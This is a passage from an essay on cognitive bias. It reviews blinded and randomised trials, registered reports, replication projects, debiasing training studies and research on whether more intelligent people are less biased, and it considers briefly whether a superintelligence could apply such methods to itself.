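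This applies to outcomes that call for judgement, such as how depressed a patient seems. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors when subjective outcomes were combined with objective ones such as death. Another large analysis, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, also found that lack of blinding can distort subjective outcomes, but that the size and even the direction of the distortion are unpredictable. Nobody can therefore correct an unblinded trial the way Bessel corrected Walbeck's times. Once knowledge of the treatment has affected the results, no analysis can reliably remove the error, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*.

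### Letting chance assign the treatment

Even perfectly blind assessors would be misled if the two groups of patients differed from the start. A doctor who believes in a new drug might, without noticing, give it to the patients who look most likely to recover. The difference in outcomes would then be

observed difference = effect of the drug + difference in the patients' prospects.

Suppose a doctor chooses which patients receive a drug that does nothing, and 70 per cent of those chosen would have recovered anyway, against 50 per cent of the others. The drug will appear to help 20 in every hundred patients who take it. If chance decides who receives it, neither the doctor's hopes nor the patients' condition can influence the choice, so the two groups' recovery rates without the drug would be equal on average. Randomisation works even for differences nobody has thought of, whereas an astronomer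 has to identify an error before subtracting it.

Mesmer himself proposed a randomised trial in 1780. He wanted to divide 24 patients by lot into two groups of twelve and treat one group while the other received ordinary medicine. Drawing lots was meant to prevent later arguments about the patients' ages, temperaments and symptoms. The Paris Faculty of Medicine refused without examining the idea. The trial would have been small, though. If 12 of the patients had been only mildly ill, there would have been a 22 per cent chance that one group received at least eight of them. Random assignment balances groups only on average, and large trials usually come much closer to balance than small ones.

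Before doctors accepted randomisation, they often assigned patients to treatments alternately. The German physician Adolf Bingel did this between 1911 and 1914 with 937 diphtheria patients, who received either antitoxin or ordinary horse serum, and only he knew which. Alternation makes similar groups, but a doctor who knows which treatment comes next can hold back a frail patient until the following turn. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. To prevent this problem, the trial assigned patients using random numbers and kept the assignments in sealed envelopes. The specialists who judged the X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug.

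### Fixing the analysis beforehand

A researcher with honestly collected, well-blinded data can still reach a false conclusion by choosing how to analyse it after seeing it. Psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Someone who tests a useless treatment on five unrelated outcomes has a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one significant result. With twenty outcomes the chance is 64 per cent. If the researcher reports only the significant result, readers cannot know about the non-significant ones. Journals make the problem worse when they prefer to publish results that support the hypothesis.

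Registered reports deal with both problems. Researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis before they have any results, and the journal decides then whether to publish. A researcher who hopes for a certain answer can no longer pick whichever analysis gives that answer without readers noticing, and the journal publishes the result even if it is disappointing.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis each paper tested was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Psychologists are very unlikely to guess right 96 per cent of the time. Nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, so part of the gap may exist because researchers used registered reports for riskier ideas or for repeating findings they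 doubted. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that the format itself also reduced selective publication and false positives.

### The classic bias experiments under the same test

Tversky and Kahneman had already found that fellow psychologists with statistical training trusted small samples far too much. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), they asked them to imagine an experiment on 20 people with a significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero, and to estimate the chance that 10 more people would give a significant result by themselves. The typical answer was 85 per cent. But with half as many people, the same effect would lie only about 2.23/√2 = 1.58 standard errors from zero, and the test required 1.64. The chance was therefore slightly below one half, even if the original result was accurate.

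Much of Tversky and Kahneman's later work on anchoring, framing and heuristics showed ordinary people making predictable errors. In the 2010s, awkwardly for a field that had documented such errors, psychologists began to find that many of their own well-known results did not hold up. They identified these results through replication, running the experiments again on new people. Large projects did this in dozens of laboratories at once, using the same materials, so that neither a small sample nor one team's enthusiasm could decide the outcome.

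*Investigating Variation in Replicability* reported the first Many Labs project, which retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, one had weak support and two failed. Klein (2018) presented the second project, which repeated 28 studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Half of them replicated by a strict standard, and one more replicated weakly. The median effect shrank from d = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

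The findings about judgement and choice did not all fare equally well.

| Finding | Project | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|
| A number mentioned in a question pulls people's estimates towards it (anchoring). | Many Labs 1 | Yes, more strongly than in the original |
| People take more risks when a disease problem describes deaths instead of lives saved (framing). | Many Labs 1 | Yes, at about half the original size |
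| People are keener to use a ticket they paid for than one they got free (sunk cost). | Many Labs 1 | Yes, though the effect is small |
| People overestimate how many others would choose as they do (false consensus). | Many Labs 2 | Yes, strongly |
| The number in a product's name pulls estimates of its sales (incidental anchoring). | Many Labs 2 | No |
| A hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully. | Many Labs 2 | No |
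| A glimpse of the American flag makes people more conservative. | Many Labs 1 | No |

Anchoring is therefore real when someone has just considered the number as a possible answer, but there is little evidence that a number in the background has the same effect. The false consensus effect matters most for Pearce because it is an egocentric bias, in which people overestimate how much their own choice tells them about everyone else. Neither project tested overconfidence or myside bias, and researchers still argue about the size of loss aversion.

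The classic judgement findings replicated rather better than research in general. By 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated*, six large projects had replicated 90 of 190 findings, or 47 per cent. A much broader test, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covered 164 papers from 54 journals and found that about 49 per cent replicated. The typical effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A failed replication doesn't always mean that the original finding was false, since the replication can also go wrong or differ in some way that matters. Still, these failures are a reason to check that humans have a bias before claiming that a superintelligence would escape it.

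### Less biased results from the same minds

Pearce was right that science has partly corrected some biases, but it has mostly corrected the results rather than the observers. Walbeck presumably went on hearing the clock and seeing the star as before, and Bessel used arithmetic to correct for the difference. A doctor in a double-blind trial may hope as strongly as ever that the drug works, but that hope can't affect the ratings.

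Scientists' minds have not improved along with their methods, since modern researchers still do much worse without those methods. The assessors who exaggerated benefits by 68 per cent were working in randomised trials, more than two centuries after the experiments at Franklin's house. The psychologists who reported 96 per cent positive results belonged to the profession that studies bias. People who know that observers are biased may still not recognise bias in themselves. Redelmeier and Ross, in *Presidential Column*, argue that only the most exceptional physicians recognise their own biases, and that most, like other people, believe they simply see things as they are.

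Scientific methods can correct a belief without removing the tendency that produced it. People had to notice each error before they could design a remedy, and a scientist who accepts the result of a blind trial ends up with a more accurate belief. But the same scientist may judge the next drug just as hopefully if nobody hides the labels. Whether training can change the tendency itself is a separate question, and the history of these methods gives little reason to assume that it can.

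### Could a single mind use these methods on itself?

A defender of Pearce can reply that it does not matter where the correction comes from. A superintelligence could run blind tests on its own judgements, choose samples at random and commit to an analysis in advance. If these procedures were part of how it thought, its conclusions would be less biased even if some of its components remained biased. This is a good reply, and software is easier to blind than a doctor, who cannot decide to forget a label after seeing it, because a programmer can keep information from one part of a program while another part uses it.

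However, the methods depend on conditions that a single mind would have to reproduce. Bessel's method needs observers whose errors differ. Two identical copies of a mind would have the same bias, so e_A − e_B would be zero however large that bias was. Copies could catch each other's random slips, but to detect a shared bias the mind would need instruments or other minds that work differently, or some direct check against the world.

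Blinding only works if people do not know who is receiving the treatment, and this might be hard to hide from a very intelligent mind. Patients and doctors sometimes guess from a drug's side effects who is receiving it, and a more capable assessor would need fewer clues. Pearce also requires a full-spectrum superintelligence to have a unified self. If that means everything it knows is available to every judgement it makes, it could not keep any part of itself blind.

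Committing to an analysis in advance works for humans because a journal keeps the plan. A mind that could rewrite its own records would have to store the plan where it couldn't change it. Otherwise, it might revise the plan and then remember the revised version as the original. It would also need a reason to test the conclusions it likes. Doctors were quick to use blind tests on Mesmer's claims, but they had these tests for about a century before using them much on their own treatments.

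Some corrections also require new observations, no matter how intelligent the thinker is. Nobody could have discovered by reflection alone that an explicit anchor changes people's estimates while a number in a product's name does not. But no trial can establish how much a stranger's pain should count compared with one's own.

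## Whether people can be trained out of biases

Blind trials and registered reports protect a study from its researcher's biases, but someone deciding whether to sell a house has only their own judgement. Others can warn that person about a bias, give them practice at avoiding it, or change the setting where they decide. Warnings and practice are meant to change the person, whereas a better setting may leave them as biased as before.

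### Warnings alone

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easy to predict once one knows it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, found that people who were told the outcome of a past event thought it had been more likely all along, even when what they were told was false. They were largely unaware that this had changed their view. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has "no discernible effect". Helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might do more.

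Warnings did little against overconfidence either. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments in which people were almost uniformly overconfident "even when warned of the difficulty of the tasks". The warning was about difficulty rather than overconfidence itself, but it should still have made people less sure of themselves than they were.

A likely reason is that a warning does not tell people how large the error is in the judgement they are making. Bessel could subtract 1.04 seconds from Walbeck's times because he had measured the difference. Someone who hears that hindsight distorts memory has no such figure, and their recollection feels accurate.

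*Debiasing* (Fischhoff, 1982) reviewed attempts to reduce both biases. It proposed four procedures: warn people about a bias, tell them which way it pushes, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length. Later programmes have combined these in different ways.

### Practice with feedback

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. Its main estimate, based on 160 results from 41 studies, is that training reduced students' likelihood of committing a bias by g = 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of trained students would do better than the average untrained student, compared with 50 per cent if the training did nothing.

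Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Every study had an unclear or high risk of bias in its design, and there were some signs that researchers published successes more readily than failures. Swaryandini and colleagues also question whether the lessons carry over to decisions outside the classroom.

Researchers have reported much larger effects for some individual programmes. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), funded by an American intelligence research agency, compared two detective games with two instructional videos. In one game, players search for a missing neighbour and must judge people and test hunches on little evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players learn how biased their own choices were and do practice problems with immediate feedback. The game takes about an hour. The matching video lasts half an hour and covers the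 same biases with definitions, acted examples and advice, but gives viewers no practice or feedback.

In two experiments, Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to a training game or video. They tested participants before the training, immediately after it, and again after 8 weeks in the first experiment or 12 weeks in the second. The first session had 243 participants in one experiment and 238 in the other, and about four-fifths of them also completed the later test. The table gives the reduction in each bias as d.

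| Bias | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias: looking mainly for evidence that fits a hypothesis | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot: thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error: explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
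| Representativeness: judging probability by resemblance | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Projection: assuming that others think and feel as oneself does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Confirmation bias overlaps with myside bias, but it can also favor a hypothesis that the person doesn't care about. The training also lowered anchoring scores, but *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes the anchoring questionnaire as too unreliable for that result to be meaningful.

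Recognising biases and avoiding them turned out to be different skills. In the first experiment, people who watched the video raised their scores on recognising biases from 35 to 69 out of 100, while people who played the game went only from 36 to 59, but the players' judgements improved more. The second video reduced representativeness errors about as much as the game over the longer term, so explanation can work without feedback if it comes with examples and a strategy.

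These values of d can't be compared with the meta-analysis's g because they compare people with their own earlier scores, and neither experiment had an untrained group. Retaking a test can itself improve scores. Korteling and colleagues describe a study by Rhodes and colleagues in which some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later they too were less biased, though the games had a larger effect.

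Projection is an egocentric bias, closely related to the false consensus effect. After 12 weeks, the game's effect on projection had halved and the video's had almost disappeared. Even a lasting improvement would mean only that people guessed others' thoughts and feelings more accurately, not that they gave them more weight.

### A semester of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a course that gave students far more practice. They compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 in three other introductory philosophy classes at the same American university. The course taught students to ignore costs they could not recover, to compare an option with the best alternative, and not to infer a cause from a correlation alone. It also taught them to expect ordinary results after extreme ones, and to avoid the gambler's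 fallacy, the belief that a run of one chance outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely.

The teacher introduces each rule with a case that hardly anyone gets wrong, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once the students have committed to the rule, they learn a rhyme for it, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses". For the rest of the semester they meet the rule in harder cases, mixed in with problems about other rules. If a student with strong views on capital punishment forgets that a falling crime rate does not prove that executions deter crime, the teacher compares the argument with the easy case.

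In the tests, students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). In one question, a man has paid a non-refundable 500-dollar deposit on a beach house but now realises he would much prefer the mountains. Students rated how strongly the deposit supported choosing the beach, and the correct answer was 1. The trained students' average rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41 over the semester, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5.

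The trained students improved on four of the five biases. Sixteen months later, Bishop and colleagues tested the same rules with new questions and reported effect sizes (d) from 0.83 to 1.06 for those four. However, these figures measure how differently the two groups' scores changed across all three tests. Judging by the averages at 16 months alone, the groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations on regression to the mean, 1.0 on correlation and causation, 1.3 on sunk costs and 1.5 on opportunity costs. These are large differences, but only 28 trained students and 66 others took the last test, which had one question for each bias.

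Bishop and colleagues also compared classes that students had chosen for themselves, and one of the three researchers taught the training course. The two groups began with very similar scores, so a difference in starting ability is unlikely to explain the result. But students who sign up for critical thinking may be keener to learn it, and those who answered an email 16 months later may have remembered more than classmates who didn't. The trained students still accepted two good arguments at nearly the same rate as before, so they hadn't simply learned to reject every argument.

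The course had no measurable effect on the gambler's fallacy. Both groups rated the fallacious argument at just over 2 out of 7 before the semester began, which left little room for improvement, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether training can reduce this bias.

### Why sunk costs are easier than probabilities

All five rules tell students which inferences to avoid. Bishop and colleagues chose them partly because training tends to work better with simple, fairly familiar rules than with calculations such as Bayes' law. To follow the sunk cost rule, a student only has to notice the forbidden reason and cross it out. Let B be the value of a week at the beach and M the value of a week in the mountains. The man has lost 500 dollars in either case, so he is comparing

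B − 500 with M − 500.

The deposit cancels out, so he can ignore it and should go to the mountains if M is greater than B.

A probability problem usually requires a number. Suppose that 2 per cent of athletes take a banned drug, and that a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who take it and 5 per cent of those who don't. By Bayes' law, the chance that an athlete with a positive test has taken the drug is

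(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067, or about 27 per cent.

Someone who has learned not to ignore how rare drug-taking is will realise that 90 per cent is too high, but to reach 27 per cent they need three figures and the right way to combine them. Feedback is also harder to give. A teacher can point to the sentence in which a student counted the deposit, but a wrong answer of 60 per cent could come from several mistakes. Outside the classroom, finding out that one athlete was innocent would not show whether 27 per cent had been a good estimate.

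Some ideas about probability can be taught, though. The course successfully taught regression to the mean, a statistical idea, as a warning against one kind of causal claim. Morewedge and colleagues' second game taught players that two things together can never be more likely than either one alone, which also requires no arithmetic. That may help explain why players improved so much on representativeness. Swaryandini and colleagues, by contrast, list representativeness among the biases that seemed hard to overcome. The studies may have tested different things under that name, which covers errors about stereotypes, sample sizes, base rates and runs of luck.

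### From the classroom to other decisions

People can reason well in one area and badly in another. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. Forecasters get clear feedback on rain almost every day. Doctors, like patients with no medical training, change which treatment they prefer when outcomes are described as death rates instead of survival rates.

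Debiasing training must therefore also show retention, meaning that the improvement lasts, and transfer, meaning that it extends to problems unlike those in the training. In 2021 Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that had followed people for at least two weeks, and none for longer than 12. Eleven of the 12 studies tested games or videos, mostly against the same few biases. Only one tested transfer by watching what people did in a different setting. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. They suspect that people often learn a trick for a particular kind of task without changing the tendency behind the bias.

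*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the training transfers. Graduate business students in Paris played the missing-neighbour game as optional training. In a separate course, with a different teacher and no mention of the game, they worked on a case about a motor-racing team that can either race and risk an expensive engine failure or withdraw and take a sure loss. The case is modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and the data show that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. Students have to compare two graphs to see this, and a student looking for reasons to race may stop at the first.

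Of the 108 students who had not yet had the training, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. This is a drop of about 13 percentage points, or 19 per cent in relative terms. The abstract on the journal's website gives the 19 per cent figure, but the paper itself gives 29 per cent, which does not fit its own results. Korteling and colleagues mistake the 19 per cent, a relative reduction, for the share of students who benefited. The estimate is also imprecise. If 72 per cent of untrained students race, the confidence interval for the number who benefit runs from about 2 to 26 in every hundred.

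In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They seem to have been less eager to build a case for the tempting option. But as Sellier and colleagues acknowledge, the students may have written down reasons for a choice they had already made.

The students picked their own training dates, so more careful students may have trained earlier. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing only those who trained within a day of the case. Among these 50 students, 85.7 per cent of those who had not yet trained chose to race, compared with 50 per cent of those who had. Students who had trained about six or seven weeks earlier raced slightly more often than those who had trained no more than 11 days earlier, but chance could easily explain the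 difference. This study is the best evidence of transfer in Korteling and colleagues' review, but the decision was a classroom exercise with no real engine at stake.

Training also seems to work on professionals. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained more than half of the people who assess national risks for one European country. The analysts heard a 15-minute lecture and then worked through the racing case as a group. Fifty-six analysts and 116 master's students completed tests before and after. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students before training, even on questions unrelated to their work, and both groups improved by about the same amount. The study had no untrained group and gave the second test straight after the session, so some of the improvement may again have come from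 practice. After training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions about confirmation bias, on average.

Both groups still thought they were less biased than other people, though by a slightly smaller margin than before. Their estimates of their own bias had no detectable relation to their actual bias or to how much they had improved. Training can therefore improve people's judgements without making them better at recognising how biased they are.

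### Changing the setting instead

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage nearly tripled the share of correct answers to probability problems without training anyone, by giving counts instead of percentages. Changing the unit can also help people compare fuel economy. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons (100/16 − 100/20), while going from 34 to 50 saves 0.94 (100/34 − 100/50). Many people assume the second change saves more. Morewedge and colleagues report that consumers find this easier to see when the label gives gallons per 100 miles. On that scale, they can keep comparing cars by subtraction and get the right answer.

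Other changes use a bias instead of preventing it. Morewedge and colleagues describe university employees who were 36 per cent more likely to get a flu jab when an email gave them an appointment they could cancel than when it gave them a link for booking one. People tend to stick with whatever happens if they do nothing, so the university made having an appointment the default. The same tendency would have led people to accept a worse default just as readily.

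However, such a remedy works only where someone has put it in place. A driver who has seen the better fuel label is no less likely to make a similar mistake about speed and travel time. Training can carry over more widely, since a student who has really learned to ignore sunk costs can apply the rule to a holiday, a career or a war. Training and better settings can also work together, because a trained person will still meet problems that the training did not cover.

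### How partial the correction is

The studies with stronger results allow a rough estimate of how much of a bias training removes.

| Study | Training and test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and colleagues | First game, average of three biases after 8 weeks | 35% |
| Morewedge and colleagues | Second game, average of three biases after 12 weeks | 24% |
| Sellier and colleagues | First game, racing decision up to 52 days later | 19% |
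| Bishop and colleagues | Semester course, sunk costs at the end of the course | 91% |
| Bishop and colleagues | Semester course, sunk costs after 16 months | 73% |

The percentages for the two games compare people's scores before and after training. The racing figure compares trained with untrained students. The figures for the course show how much closer trained students came to the correct answer of 1 than untrained students did. At the end of the semester, trained students were 0.41 points away from it and untrained students were 4.55 points away, a difference of 91 per cent. The course had its largest immediate effect on sunk costs, so 91 per cent is close to the best result in these studies, and it came after months of practice on a single simple rule.

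Pearce's "partial correction" therefore fairly describes what training does to individuals, although the typical effect in the meta-analysis is small. But the students in these studies learned particular rules from people who already knew the right answers, and did not need to become more intelligent to do so. The most successful programmes relied on feedback that only such people could give. A mind that had surpassed its teachers would need another source of feedback, and it would have no practice problems for biases that nobody had yet identified.

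## Whether more intelligent people are less biased

Pearce assumed that more knowledge or intelligence would correct biases further. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but psychologists have tested whether people with higher cognitive ability, as measured by intelligence tests, make fewer of the classic errors. They do somewhat better on many bias tests but no better than other people on some, including most tests of myside bias.

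### Biases with and without a link to ability

The best-known research on this question comes from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. Participants with higher cognitive ability were as prone as the others to anchoring, framing effects, the sunk cost effect and myside bias. They were also as likely to judge a decision by its outcome, and to ignore how common something is when estimating its probability.

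The list includes the conjunction effect. People read that a woman called Linda cares deeply about discrimination and social justice and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Many then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four errors that abler people did tend to avoid:

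- Denominator neglect: someone would rather draw from a bowl with 8 winning tickets in 100 than from one with 1 in 10, because 8 is more than 1.
- Probability matching: someone who knows that 70 per cent of the cards in a pack are red guesses "red" 70 per cent of the time. They will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but would be right 70 per cent of the time if they always guessed red.
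- Belief bias: someone accepts the argument "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things". The conclusion is true, but it does not follow.
- Matching bias: four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Asked to check the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back, people turn over A and 4, which match the words of the rule. Only A and 7 could break it.

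### Seeing one version of a problem or both

Whether intelligence matters can depend on the experiment's design. In the disease problem, one group reads about lives saved and another reads about deaths (a between-subjects design). Someone who sees only one version has no hint that the wording matters. In a within-subjects design, the same person answers both versions and can notice that they describe the same outcome. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) says that framing, anchoring, the conjunction effect and several other classic effects are "quite independent of intelligence" when each person sees only one version.

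Kahneman once remarked that much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment, in which each person sees only one version of a problem. A patient who hears that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate does not usually hear a second doctor call it a 10 per cent death rate. If Kahneman is right, between-subjects results are the better guide to how cognitive ability affects everyday decisions.

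They are also harder to interpret. To find out whether ability helps, an experimenter has to compare the gap between the two groups' answers among more able people with the same gap among less able people. With four groups of equal size, the margin of error on that comparison is twice as large as on the overall effect, so a small study could easily miss a modest advantage for more able people.

More intelligent people do have an advantage on other tests. Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on many problems of probability and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so intelligence accounts for about 4 to 12 per cent of the differences in performance on these problems.

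### Three steps to avoiding an error

Stanovich and West explain these results by what a person has to do to avoid an error. The most famous example is a puzzle by the economist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

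To get this right, a person must know enough arithmetic, notice that the answer that came to mind might be wrong, and override it by holding it back while they work out a better one. Stanovich, in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, uses these steps to classify errors by where the reasoning failed. Someone who has never learned about false positives will misread a medical test because they lack the relevant rule. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents even though they certainly knew the arithmetic, so they must have failed at a later step.

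Intelligence helps mainly with overriding, which takes working memory and concentration. It makes little difference if people don't know the rule or see no reason to use it. Suppose that 90 per cent of people know a rule, and that one in ten of those who know it notice that it applies. If abler people then override their first answer 90 per cent of the time and less able people 60 per cent, the shares who get the right answer are

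0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8 per cent and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 5 per cent.

Very few studies could detect that difference. If the instructions point out the rule, so that everyone who knows it notices that it applies, the shares rise to 81 and 54 per cent.

In one test of belief bias, the instructions tell people to assume that all the premises are true, however odd they seem, and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. The premises are that all things that are smoked are good for your health and that cigarettes are smoked. The conclusion is that cigarettes are good for your health, and people with higher cognitive ability are better at accepting that it follows. Thompson (2018) cites an experiment in which telling people to reason logically made them more accurate, but only if they had a high capacity for reasoning.

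Noticing one's errors depends partly on temperament. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, gave 250 people seven bias tasks. They argue that people check for errors more when they are less confident in their answers and want to be surer before acting. Reasoning ability also helped, but it is separate from temperament, and a very able person can be too confident to check.

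This account is incomplete, though, because it assumes that the first answer is biased and that deliberate thought then corrects it. Thompson found that more intelligent people were more likely to be right in their first, intuitive answer, as Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) describe in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. These people may have practised the rules of probability so much that they use them automatically, in which case they had no biased answer to override.

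### One-sided reasoning among able people

Myside bias is the bias least related to ability. When the psychologist David Perkins asked people for arguments about an issue, the more intelligent ones produced more arguments in total, but their advantage was much smaller for arguments against their own side. Paul Klaczynski asked people to criticise flawed experiments, some with conclusions they agreed with and some with conclusions they didn't. Those with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds of experiment, but they were just as biased against the experiments they disagreed with.

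Stanovich and West also looked at opinions that suit the people who hold them. Smokers were less likely than other people to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept the health risks of alcohol. People who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorism. In all, Stanovich and West found such a bias on 15 policy positions. When they divided their large sample of students by cognitive ability, the bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of the 15.

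In another experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, an American car that Germany was considering banning, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The figures were actually the Explorer's. Students above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it. This finding is among the closest to Pearce's concern with partiality, because the students judged a foreign product more strictly than one from their own country.

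None of these tasks included instructions to set opinions aside, so under the three-step account, ability should make little difference. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) suggest a further reason, which is that myside bias involves convictions that people are emotionally attached to and cannot simply check. For example, someone can look up whether health care is the second largest item in the American federal budget, but not whether Americans spend too much on it.

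Even people who value open-mindedness show myside bias, and their scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking do not predict who will avoid it. The questionnaire, used by Stanovich and Toplak, asks whether people agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Scores on a longer version were related to performance on all 20 parts of a test of rational thinking, and for 17 of those parts they helped predict performance even after cognitive ability was taken into account.

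There may be no general tendency toward bias for intelligence to predict. People who are very one-sided about one subject tend not to be especially one-sided about another, while some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that it may be better to study the beliefs than the people who hold them.

They also question whether myside bias is always an error. Suppose a doctor with good evidence that a vaccine is safe reads a single study that concludes the opposite. By Bayes' law, she should think the study more likely to be flawed than if it had agreed with the other evidence. A more intelligent doctor would have no reason to drop this caution. However, this reasoning can't easily justify the bias of the students in the car experiment, since both groups read the same statistics from the same government department.

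### Are clever people blinder to their own biases?

In a study published in 2012, West, Stanovich and Russell Meserve described various biases to people and asked them to rate how prone they themselves and the average person were to each. The difference between the two ratings measures the bias blind spot. People who scored higher on several measures of cognitive sophistication, including college admission tests and Frederick's puzzles, had larger blind spots. Many people took this to show that clever people are more biased than others.

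But people can have a larger blind spot without being more biased. Suppose two students are equally prone to anchoring and both rate the average person 5 out of 7. If the abler one rates herself 3 and the other rates himself 4, her blind spot is twice as large, but her estimates are no worse than his. The study also measured several biases directly, and how biased people were generally had little to do with their sophistication or the size of their blind spot. Abler people weren't more biased, but they overestimated how much less biased they were than others.

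Even the link between ability and the blind spot is uncertain. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) point out that a 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found no relation between the blind spot and verbal admission scores, and a slightly negative one with mathematics scores. Scopelliti's team asked about social biases such as favouring one's own group, while West's team asked about errors such as neglecting base rates, so the two studies may have measured different things. Both also relied on self-reported test scores, and people who underestimate their own bias might also exaggerate their scores.

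Mandel and colleagues instead gave people a proper test of ability. In two experiments with 1,057 participants, they examined 18 biases and compared three explanations of the blind spot. One was that people who claim to be less biased than others really are less biased. Another was that people judge themselves by looking inward, where biases are hard to see, and judge others by how people generally behave.

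The third explanation, which received the most support, is that the questionnaire itself produces much of the effect. Participants read that people tend to show a certain bias, and then rate themselves and the average respondent. The description gives them good reason to think the average respondent is biased, but no specific information about themselves. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of people placed others above the midpoint of the scale on average, and only 50 per cent placed themselves there. Participants' ratings of themselves also varied more, as expected if the description influenced only their ratings of others. If this explanation is right, part of the blind spot may be a sensible response to the wording rather than a failure of self-knowledge.

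### Evidence that ability matters more

Most of Stanovich and West's participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* estimated that one of their main samples came from the upper half of people who take the American college admission test, and suspected that a sample of the whole population would show much higher correlations.

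Psychologists call this restriction of range, and its effect can be large. Suppose ability and resistance to a bias correlate at 0.50 in the whole population. Among students whose ability scores spread only 60 per cent as widely, the correlation would be about 0.33.

Unreliable tests reduce it further. Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

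Intelligence tests are very reliable, but a bias test may be much less reliable because it consists of a single question. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the correlation of 0.33 among students would shrink to 0.17, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a small sample.

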